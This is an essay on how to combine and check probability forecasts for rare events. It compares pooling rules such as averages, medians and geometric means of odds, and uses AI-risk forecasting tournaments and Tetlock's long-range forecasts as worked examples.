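You cannot tell from the probabilities alone which rule is right for a rare outcome, as two readers' comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrate. In one example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is 1%, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. In the other, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine judge by the sequence's length and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known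 variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says one in ten. Their estimates match those in the lottery example, but here even the average is too low.

### What each rule breaks

For a set of scenarios, the pooled probabilities should also fit together. Medians often don't, as in the 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios:

| | Deal | Race | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Person 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
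| Person 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The medians sum to 90%. The median for "deal or race" is 70%, but the separate medians for a deal and a race sum to 60%.

The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% if organisers apply it to one scenario at a time. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts each give 50% to a different scenario and 25% to each of the other two. Each scenario then gets about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

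The logarithmic pool always sums to 100%, but its results depend on how somebody drew up the list. Suppose one person gives a deal, a race and neither 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. They agree that "neither" has a 10% chance. The square roots of the products are 0.283, 0.283 and 0.100, which sum to 0.666, so "neither" gets

0.100 / 0.666 = 0.15.

If the organiser merges the deal and the race into one scenario beforehand, both people give it 90%, and "neither" gets 10%. The extra five points come entirely from their disagreement about how to divide that 90% between the deal and the race. In the experiments on partition dependence, changing the list of scenarios changed people's answers, but here it changes the combined result even though nobody's opinion has changed.

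The linear pool gives "neither" 10% on both lists. It fails a different test, which concerns news. Suppose both people learn that a deal is impossible and rescale their other probabilities. The first now gives "neither" 50% and the second 11%, for an average of 31%. But if the organiser averages their original answers first and then rules out the deal, "neither" gets

0.10 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.18.

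The logarithmic pool gives 26% in both cases because eliminating some possibilities leaves the ratios between the remaining pooled probabilities unchanged (*Composite Bayesian inference*, 2015).

The linear pool has a reasonable defence, because the inconsistency arises only when the organiser keeps equal weights after learning something about the two people. The first person had given a deal 80%, so the news is evidence that the second person was the better judge. If the organiser reweights the two in proportion to the chance each had given to "no deal" (20% and 90%), the weighted average of their updated answers is also 18%.

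### The theorems behind the trade-offs

These failures aren't accidents of the examples. Results by Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981, which Dietrich and List set out, concern partitions with at least three possibilities. For these, linear pools are the only rules that meet three conditions:

- The pooled probabilities are always coherent.
- If everyone has the same opinion, the group adopts it.
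- The pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event.

McConway showed that the last condition is equivalent to marginalisation, which means the group gets the same probability for "deal or race" whether organisers pool the full list and then add, or add each person's answers first and then pool. The median satisfies the second and third conditions, so by the theorem it must violate coherence for some sets of answers.

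A linear pool must also give each person the same weight on every scenario. Suppose the first person in the earlier pair were the expert on deals and the second the expert on races. Giving each full weight on their own subject would put both a deal and a race at 80%, for a total of 160%. Organisers who want to weight people by subject have to apply the weights to separate inputs that cannot contradict each other in this way, such as the chance of a treaty and the chance of harm given a treaty.

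Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, which means that updating on evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating after pooling, provided that everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence supports each possibility. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only such formula under certain regularity conditions. Without those conditions, other formulas are also externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described the full set, which includes versions in which a person's weight depends on the opinions in the group. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that single out the ordinary logarithmic pool to be technical and not very compelling in themselves.

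Together, the theorems explain why nobody has found a rule without these faults. Coherence, unanimity and marginalisation require a linear pool, but a linear pool that gives weight to more than one person fails external Bayesianity. The only way to satisfy all these conditions is to follow one person and ignore the rest. Genest similarly concluded that two appealing axioms together produce a consensus that ignores all but one opinion.

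| Rule | Scenarios always sum to 100% | A scenario's figure doesn't depend on the rest of the list | Updating can come before or after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic pool | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds, one scenario at a time | No | Yes | Only with two outcomes |
| Median | No | Yes | Only with two outcomes and an odd number of people |

Each fault lets someone influence the result. With a logarithmic pool, whoever draws up the list can raise or lower a scenario's probability. With a linear pool, someone who holds relevant news can influence the result by choosing whether to release it before or after the group pools its opinions.

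Some statisticians doubt that a group has to meet these standards. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley and others argued that a pooled distribution isn't the belief of any single person and so needn't behave like one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) also objects to marginalisation as a goal. In its example, a man wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal home is in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors for joint probabilities covering both the state and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks Nixon probably is an extraterrestrial, the man has a good reason to ignore that professor's view on the state as well. A rule that uses only the probabilities for the two states discards this information.

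In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden match proper scoring rules with pooling rules. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) summarises the result as showing that the matching pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting one expert chosen at random.

Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Trusting one at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Their average, 30%, scores 0.49 or 0.09, which is better by 0.04 either way. For the logarithmic score, the best choice is the geometric mean of their odds (the logarithmic pool), which gives 25% and is better than a random expert by 0.11 either way. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has the same reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the logarithmic pool.

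### Pooling before or after multiplying

Scenario planners usually need to pool people's probabilities and multiply the chance of a scenario by the risk within it, and the order of these steps affects the result. Suppose one person gives a scenario a 90% chance and puts the risk of harm within it at 50%. A second person puts both at 10%. Both think there is no risk outside the scenario. If the organiser multiplies first, their total risks are 45% and 1%, which average 23%. If the organiser averages each input first, the scenario has a 50% chance and the risk within it is 30%, so the total risk is 15%.

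The eight-point gap arises because the person who thinks the scenario likely also thinks it dangerous. Averaging the inputs separately discards that connection. A linear pool of the two people's complete opinions keeps it, and implies that the risk within the scenario is

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.46,

not 30%. Each person's estimate of the risk counts in proportion to how likely they think the scenario is. Multiplying 46% by the pooled 50% chance of the scenario gives 23% again.

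The geometric mean of odds reverses the direction of the gap:

| Rule | Pool the totals | Pool each input, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 23% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Averaging the totals is defensible when each person has one connected picture of the world and the organiser thinks one of these pictures is roughly right but can't tell which. For example, someone who thinks governments are reckless may consider a race both likely and dangerous. These conditions usually hold when every panel member answers every question. The same reasoning explains why shared causes matter when one person estimates a chain of steps.

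Pooling each input first is defensible when the inputs draw on separate knowledge and being right about one is no sign of being right about the other. A diplomat may know a lot about treaties and little about training AI, while an engineer may have the opposite strengths. Dietrich and List have worked out a general version, which they call premise-based, where the group pools its opinions on certain basic claims and derives the rest. If the first person in the example is the diplomat and the second the engineer, the organiser might even use just the diplomat's 90% for one input and the engineer's 10% for the other, which multiply to 9%.

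Organisers can't choose between these routes if they have published only a median or a range for each input. They need each person's full set of answers, but *AI 2040* doesn't give these for any of its authors.

### Repairing answers that don't fit together

The theorems assume that each person is coherent and has answered every question, but real panellists are often incoherent and often skip questions. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes a remedy that Osherson and Vardi proposed in 2006, called the coherent approximation principle. It selects the coherent set of probabilities that requires the smallest total change to everyone's answers.

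If "as little as possible" refers to squared differences, repair changes the bettor's 75% for a deal and 30% for no deal to 72.5% and 27.5%. If a colleague gives 40% and 60%, their average for a deal is 56.25% whether the answers are repaired before or after averaging. The answers can instead be scaled down in proportion until they sum to 100%, but then repairing first gives 55.7% and averaging first gives 56.1%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) examines which combinations of pooling and repair give the same result in either order.

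*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) extends the method to people who skip questions by counting only the answers given. In the earlier example of a survey with a blank, one respondent gave takeover, war and "other" 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second gave 60%, a blank and 40%, so the simple averages summed to 115%. The coherent set with the smallest total squared change from the answers given is 51.25% for takeover, 22.5% for war and 26.25% for "other". War falls the most from its average because only one respondent gave a figure for it.

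The repair doesn't establish what the second respondent meant by the blank, though. They may have intended 60% and 40% as shares of the risk not due to war. Accepting the first respondent's 30% for war would turn those answers into 42% and 28%, and the averages would be 46%, 30% and 24%.

As with the bettor, moving to the nearest coherent set always improves the total Brier score, but the gain can be tiny. Raising the three medians of 30% to a third each improves the total score only from 0.670 to 0.667. However, Predd and colleagues found that their adjustments made groups' forecasts about sport and the economy more accurate. Later work, such as *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, also gives more weight to people whose own answers are more coherent.

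Large sets of questions are harder to repair, because 20 yes-or-no claims allow more than a million combinations of outcomes. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, looks for methods that remain practical at that size. A repaired figure also depends on which other questions the organiser asked. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises this objection to rescaling geometric means. In its example, a scenario's probability rises from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because the experts also answered questions about the other two scenarios.

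### Pushing the pooled figure outwards

So far, every pooled probability for a single claim has fallen between the lowest and highest answers, but sometimes a probability outside that range is more sensible. In another example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that moves them to 25%. Each piece of evidence is three to one against the claim, so together they are nine to one against, and someone who knew both would say 10%. If the experts had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the same reasoning would give 50%.

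Dietrich and List call the corresponding rule multiplicative pooling. With a shared starting probability, or prior, and n people,

pooled odds = product of everyone's odds / (prior odds)^(n − 1).

Dietrich and List's "Probabilistic Opinion Pooling" recommends multiplicative pooling when all the information beyond the prior is private, and logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. It argues that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure, for instance when a committee owes every member equal influence, but not as a way of using the evidence well.

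Most panels have some shared and some private information. Extremising is a rough correction for the private part, usually made by multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by a factor above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2014. First, forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to err towards the middle than away from it, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Second, cautious forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the evidence, although the group as a whole may have it.

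In a 2014 study by Satopää, Baron and colleagues, the best factors ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. Applying those factors to the five forecasters' 1.4% gives anything from 0.7% to about one in 15 million. A correction that makes little difference to a forecast of 60% can reduce a small probability to almost zero.

The usual form also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point, which makes little sense for a disaster that nobody would have thought likely in the first place. Neyman and Roughgarden's method in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) moves the average away from the prior instead. When there are many experts, the factor with the best worst-case guarantee is about 1.73. Suppose, for illustration, that it applies to the five forecasters. If their prior was 5%, their average of 7.3% becomes

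5% + 1.73 × (7.3% − 5%) = 9%.

If their prior was 10%, the same method lowers the average to 5.3%. So the direction of the correction depends on the prior, which the forecasters may never have stated.

The guarantee requires that each additional expert adds less than the one before, a condition that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, calls projective substitutes. A card game shows how this condition can fail. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the player with the king wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each puts the third player's chance of winning at 50%. This means neither of them has the king, so the third player is certain to win. Neither answer is very informative alone, but the two together are enough to identify the winner. Any average of them would still be 50%.

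### Which rule has predicted best

A widely discussed case for making the geometric mean of odds the default relies mainly on a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, who pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the average or the median, and extremising improved the scores further. Two other arguments for it are that it satisfies external Bayesianity and that an average barely changes when an informed person says one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000.

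In reply, another forecaster tested the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with a median of 78 forecasters each. Lower scores are better:

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, more weight on recent forecasts | Logarithmic, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
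| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean of odds again beat the average and the median. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved the average's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean. Extremising by a factor of 2.5 made the logarithmic scores clearly worse. A factor of 1.5 did better on recent questions, but the tester had chosen it after seeing the results. The critic who ran the main comparison instead chose each factor using only the previous 100 questions. Over the latest 200 or so questions, those extremised forecasts scored almost the same as the median and the ordinary geometric mean.

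Critics of the geometric mean argue that it outperformed the average for reasons specific to these forecasters. It usually gives more extreme answers than the average, which helps if people are too cautious, and Metaculus forecasters were considerably too cautious before 2020. They also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which favours any rule that gives low probabilities. When the advocate extremised both rules by the factor that worked best for each, their Brier scores were identical and the geometric mean did only slightly better on the logarithmic score.

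Another objection to the geometric mean of odds is that it can lead to bad decisions, as in the electrician example. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a $500 billion disaster, and two experts put the chance of the disaster at 10% and 0.1%. Using the average of their probabilities, 5.05%, the precaution has an expected benefit of about $25 billion. Using their geometric mean of odds, about 1%, the expected benefit is only about $5 billion, so the government should decline it. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the geometric mean reduces the expected benefit to about $5 million, however good the first expert's reasons are. The geometric mean's advocate accepted part of this objection, and now recommends averaging probabilities when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and using the geometric mean when each person has already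 weighed everything they know.

How much influence an extreme probability should have depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric mean did better. The essay itself describes the opposite case, in which two experts forecast the result of 20 coin tosses. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something, although 10% is less extreme. Similarly, the forecaster who gives an AI disaster 30% may have evidence that the other four lack, or may be wrong.

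The published comparisons provide little evidence about such cases. The Metaculus test recorded forecasts only from 1% to 99%, so answers of 0.1% and 0.3% would both have counted as 1%. Raising those two answers to 1% would increase the five forecasters' geometric mean from 1.4% to 2.9% but barely change their average. In Seaver's 1978 experiment, the two rules performed about equally well, but the individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules nearly agree. A factor or rule that suits 78 people who follow the news separately also may not suit eight specialists who have all read the same reports.

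### How far to move towards the group

A person who sees a pooled figure still has to decide what to believe. In principle, she should treat other people's probabilities as evidence, asking how likely those people would be to give those answers if the disaster were coming, and how likely if it weren't. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling and point out that it needs a model that nobody can readily supply.

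A simple model gives some guidance. Suppose everyone's estimate, as the logarithm of odds, is the right answer plus an error of the same typical size. Her error is independent of her colleagues' errors, but theirs have a correlation of r with one another, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Her n colleagues are then worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people, and she should move a fraction m / (m + 1) of the way towards their pooled figure.

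Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1% and the pooled figure from nine colleagues is 10%. If the colleagues' errors are independent, she should move nine-tenths of the way towards their figure in log-odds, to 8%. If they all rely on the same few reports, so that the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.8, the nine count as only 1.2 independent people, and she should move to 3.6%. If they had all copied one another, they would count as one person, and she should move halfway.

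The answer changes if she has relied on those reports too. In the model, her error is then as correlated with theirs as theirs are with one another, so all ten estimates should get equal weight. She should again move nine-tenths of the way to the others' average, because averaging still removes individual errors. But the group's figure can't be much better than the reports, so she has no reason to extremise it.

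She should also avoid moving halfway towards each colleague in turn. Starting at 20%, she would reach 55% if she heard 40% and then 80%, but 45% if she heard them in the opposite order. Moving halfway the first time and a third of the way the second time gives the ordinary average of the three estimates, about 47%, in either order.

The average needs a different correction when people's views affect whether they end up in the sample. Suppose informed people are evenly split between those who put the risk at 20% and those who put it at 1%, and the worried ones are four times as likely to take a job in AI safety. In a survey of the field, eight in ten respondents will then say 20%, and the average will be 16.2%. Giving each worried respondent a quarter of the weight of each other respondent restores the even split and lowers the average to 10.5%. This is relevant to the 2020 survey of AI safety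 and governance researchers, who mostly worked for organisations that already took the risk seriously, because people who dismiss the risk rarely choose to work on it.

The four-to-one ratio could instead arise because people start evenly split and those who study the subject become worried by what they learn. In that case, reweighting discards the best evidence in the survey. Knowing what the respondents believed before they entered the field, and which arguments changed their minds, would help distinguish the two explanations. An outsider can also examine those arguments directly, since their quality doesn't depend on whether the group is representative.

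Finally, people can count the same disagreement twice. Carlsmith, for instance, had already allowed for lower estimates before he saw the superforecasters'. If everyone on a panel has done the same, their agreement can mislead, as it can in the last round of a Delphi study. Organisers can reduce this by asking each person for two figures and pooling only the one based on that person's own reading of the evidence. The other, which also takes other people's views into account, is the one that person should act on.

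## Calibration when the outcome is rare or has never happened

An organiser who has pooled a panel's answers still doesn't know how far to trust the result. She could check a weather forecaster by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened over a few hundred days. A panel that forecasts human extinction or a treaty on AI has no such record, and she would learn less than she might expect from even a long record of forecasting other unlikely events.

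### How many questions a check needs

Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to every event on a long list, a rival gives each of them 0.1%, and the first forecaster is right. When an event happens, the evidence favours her by 10 to 1, because she gave it ten times the probability. When an event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the rival by 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. The natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio is the gap between their logarithmic scores, and the gaps add up over independent questions. The expected gap per question is

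0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407.

For the record to favour her by 20 to 1, the gaps must add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing that by 0.01407 gives 213, so the check takes about 210 independent resolved questions on average. If the rival is right instead, the expected gap in his favour is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) = −0.00230 + 0.00904 = 0.00674,

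and the check takes about 445 questions. He needs more because his evidence consists mostly of events that fail to happen, each of which counts for very little.

On the Brier score the two forecasters look almost identical. If 1% is right, the expected difference per question is

0.01 × (0.999² − 0.99²) + 0.99 × (0.001² − 0.01²) = 0.000081,

which is simply (0.01 − 0.001)². Their expected scores are 0.0099 and 0.00998, so an organiser who publishes three decimal places would probably report a tie.

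The 213 is also only an average. If 1% is right, these are the records that 213 questions could produce:

| Events that happen | Chance of that many | Forecast the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.1%, by 7 to 1 |
| One | 25% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Two | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| Three or more | 36% | 1%, by about 150 to 1 or more |

The better forecaster therefore has only a 36% chance of being ahead by 20 to 1 at that point, and a 12% chance of being well behind.

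The number of questions needed to tell two probabilities apart grows as the probabilities shrink. About 21 questions are enough to distinguish a true probability of 10% from a rival estimate of 1%, but distinguishing a true 0.1% from a rival estimate of 0.01% takes more than 2,100.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are, since many depend on how fast the technology improves. If the outcomes of every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.05, 210 questions would carry roughly as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the equivalent number could never exceed 20.

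### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get careful forecasts of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and forecast many shorter-run developments.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to improve them and the written reasons behind them. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used the idea behind reciprocal scoring and rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It also gave prizes for good explanations.

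The median forecasts about AI were:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%.

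The two groups disagreed less about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast for 2100 by its median catastrophe forecast suggests that experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of leading to extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. Ratios of medians are rough, but the superforecasters' figure for nuclear catastrophes, calculated the same way, is only about 2%.

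Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't explain much of the disagreement either. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same people's medians for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%. The assumption therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold.

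The extinction forecasts for 2100 cannot usefully be checked against the outcome, because there will be only one. If the experts' 3% is right, it would take about 83 independent cases on average for the evidence to favour it over the superforecasters' 0.38% by 20 to 1. Survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 to 0.97). Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts.

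### Why the two groups did not converge

The organisers hoped that discussion would produce good forecasts where a track record could not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to contribute their knowledge and superforecasters their skill at prediction, and for the two groups to agree on forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

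Some of the reasons seem to be practical. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply to a question in the comment threads. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Experts and superforecasters began to exchange arguments only after months of work, when many people had lost interest. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

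About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the most serious risks to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' higher estimates may therefore partly reflect who took part, as in the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers.

The institute hoped that skill at predicting other people's forecasts might show whom to believe. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI experts. These results only weakly support low estimates, partly because the expert figure comes from just five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years, so their skill at this is weak evidence that they can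 judge extinction risk.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

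Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting "no" scores very well on such questions until one of the events occurs.

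Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

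| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would pass the 20-to-1 standard if the questions were independent. But faster progress in language models probably caused all four outcomes. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only that of a typical question among the four, about 2.8 to 1. These four questions are also the ones that surprised people, and across all 38 questions the experts had no clear advantage.

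On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for the superforecasters and 0.60 million for the experts. So the participants did not underestimate technological progress in general.

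The institute also wanted to know whether accurate forecasters worry more or less about the long run. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. With 169 participants at most, the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1, and luck on 38 questions makes individual accuracy scores noisy. Still, this record gives no support for rejecting the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% on the ground that the other group forecasts better.

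More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Records over longer periods are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are so vague that no one can judge whether they came true. An exception is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgement, collected in 1988 and 1997. Its 25-year questions had all resolved by 2022. Tetlock and his co-authors released the results in 2023 and published them in a journal as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts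 of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

The forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

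Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. In both fields, accuracy fell as people forecast further ahead, about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

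A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that specialists did remarkably well even at 25 years. In a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that didn't, specialists would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. But the follow-up suggests that most of the questions were easier than those in other tournaments.

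The study shows that people can sometimes forecast politics decades ahead, which some sceptics had thought impossible. It provides much less evidence about rare events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so what it shows about who could spot a future nuclear power rests on three countries. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the record can't distinguish forecasters who would have said 1% from those who would have said 0.1%.

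In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists have the better logarithmic scores so far, at 0.09 against 0.21 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues also scored the forecasts against an imaginary history in which a nuclear war breaks out by 2007, and there the specialists do worse, at 3.21 against 2.63.

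A single event could have reversed the ranking. The forecaster who gives a disaster the lowest probability will rank first in every year without one, whether or not that probability was reasonable.

### What mistakes about AI progress imply for governance

In 2026, after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. But when the AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* against events, it judged that progress had been slower than the scenario described. These findings are consistent, because progress can be faster than a typical expert expects and still slower than a deliberately fast scenario. The slow start also doesn't refute the project's probabilities, since the scenario describes only one of the futures its authors thought possible.

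Anyone who relies on an expert panel's dates for AI capabilities has some reason to move them earlier. It is harder to say what the same mistakes imply for a treaty. Suppose an analyst gives fast progress a 25% chance, and thinks a US–China deal has a 30% chance if progress is fast and 15% if it isn't, because rapid progress would frighten both governments. Her total for the deal is

(0.25 × 0.30) + (0.75 × 0.15) = 0.1875,

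or about 19%. If the benchmark results persuade her to raise fast progress to 60%, the deal rises to 24%. A colleague who thinks that fast progress makes governments race would swap the 30% and the 15%. The same news would lower his figure from 26% to 21%. Even a large correction about technology moves the forecast of a deal by only about five points here, and the direction depends on a political judgement that no benchmark can test.

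Forecasters who were right about AI benchmarks will not necessarily be right about politics. In Tetlock's study, specialists did better than non-specialists on questions about nuclear weapons but not on questions about borders, although both concern how states behave. A forecaster who predicted that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics has shown some understanding of AI research but may know very little about how the Chinese government negotiates.

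### Reference classes

When there is no track record, forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and use the share in which the event happened. For a deal on AI training, one candidate is arms-control negotiations between rival great powers. If six of 20 such negotiations produced a treaty within ten years (the figures here are invented), the starting estimate is 30%. Another candidate is proposals to cap a profitable civilian technology. If one in 50 of those succeeded, the starting estimate is 2%.

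AI belongs to both classes and to many others. Averaging the two figures gives 16%, but adding a third class would change the result, and the counts don't determine how much weight each class deserves. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because the more closely the cases must resemble a deal on AI training, the fewer there are. Eventually the class contains only the deal itself, which hasn't happened.

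Tetlock and colleagues faced this difficulty when they chose which countries to include. Three of the 21 candidates on the 1988 list declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the list had included all of the world's roughly 200 states, the same three declarations would have given a rate of 1.5%. The researchers excluded places like Iceland and Fiji by asking whether a country had a weapons programme, had once had one, or could plausibly build a bomb. These criteria are sensible, but they already rely on a good deal of expert judgement about what causes proliferation.

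A forecaster can at least choose the reference classes before looking at the counts, and publish the base rate from each. The spread between those rates is a fair indication of how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. A panel could also discuss which features of the cases made a treaty more likely, which is usually a better use of its time than arguing about a single base rate.

### Laplace's rule

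Some events have no past cases at all. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that still gives an answer. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every long-run frequency from 0% to 100% was equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. Under this rule, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1 / (n + 2) chance of happening in the next one.

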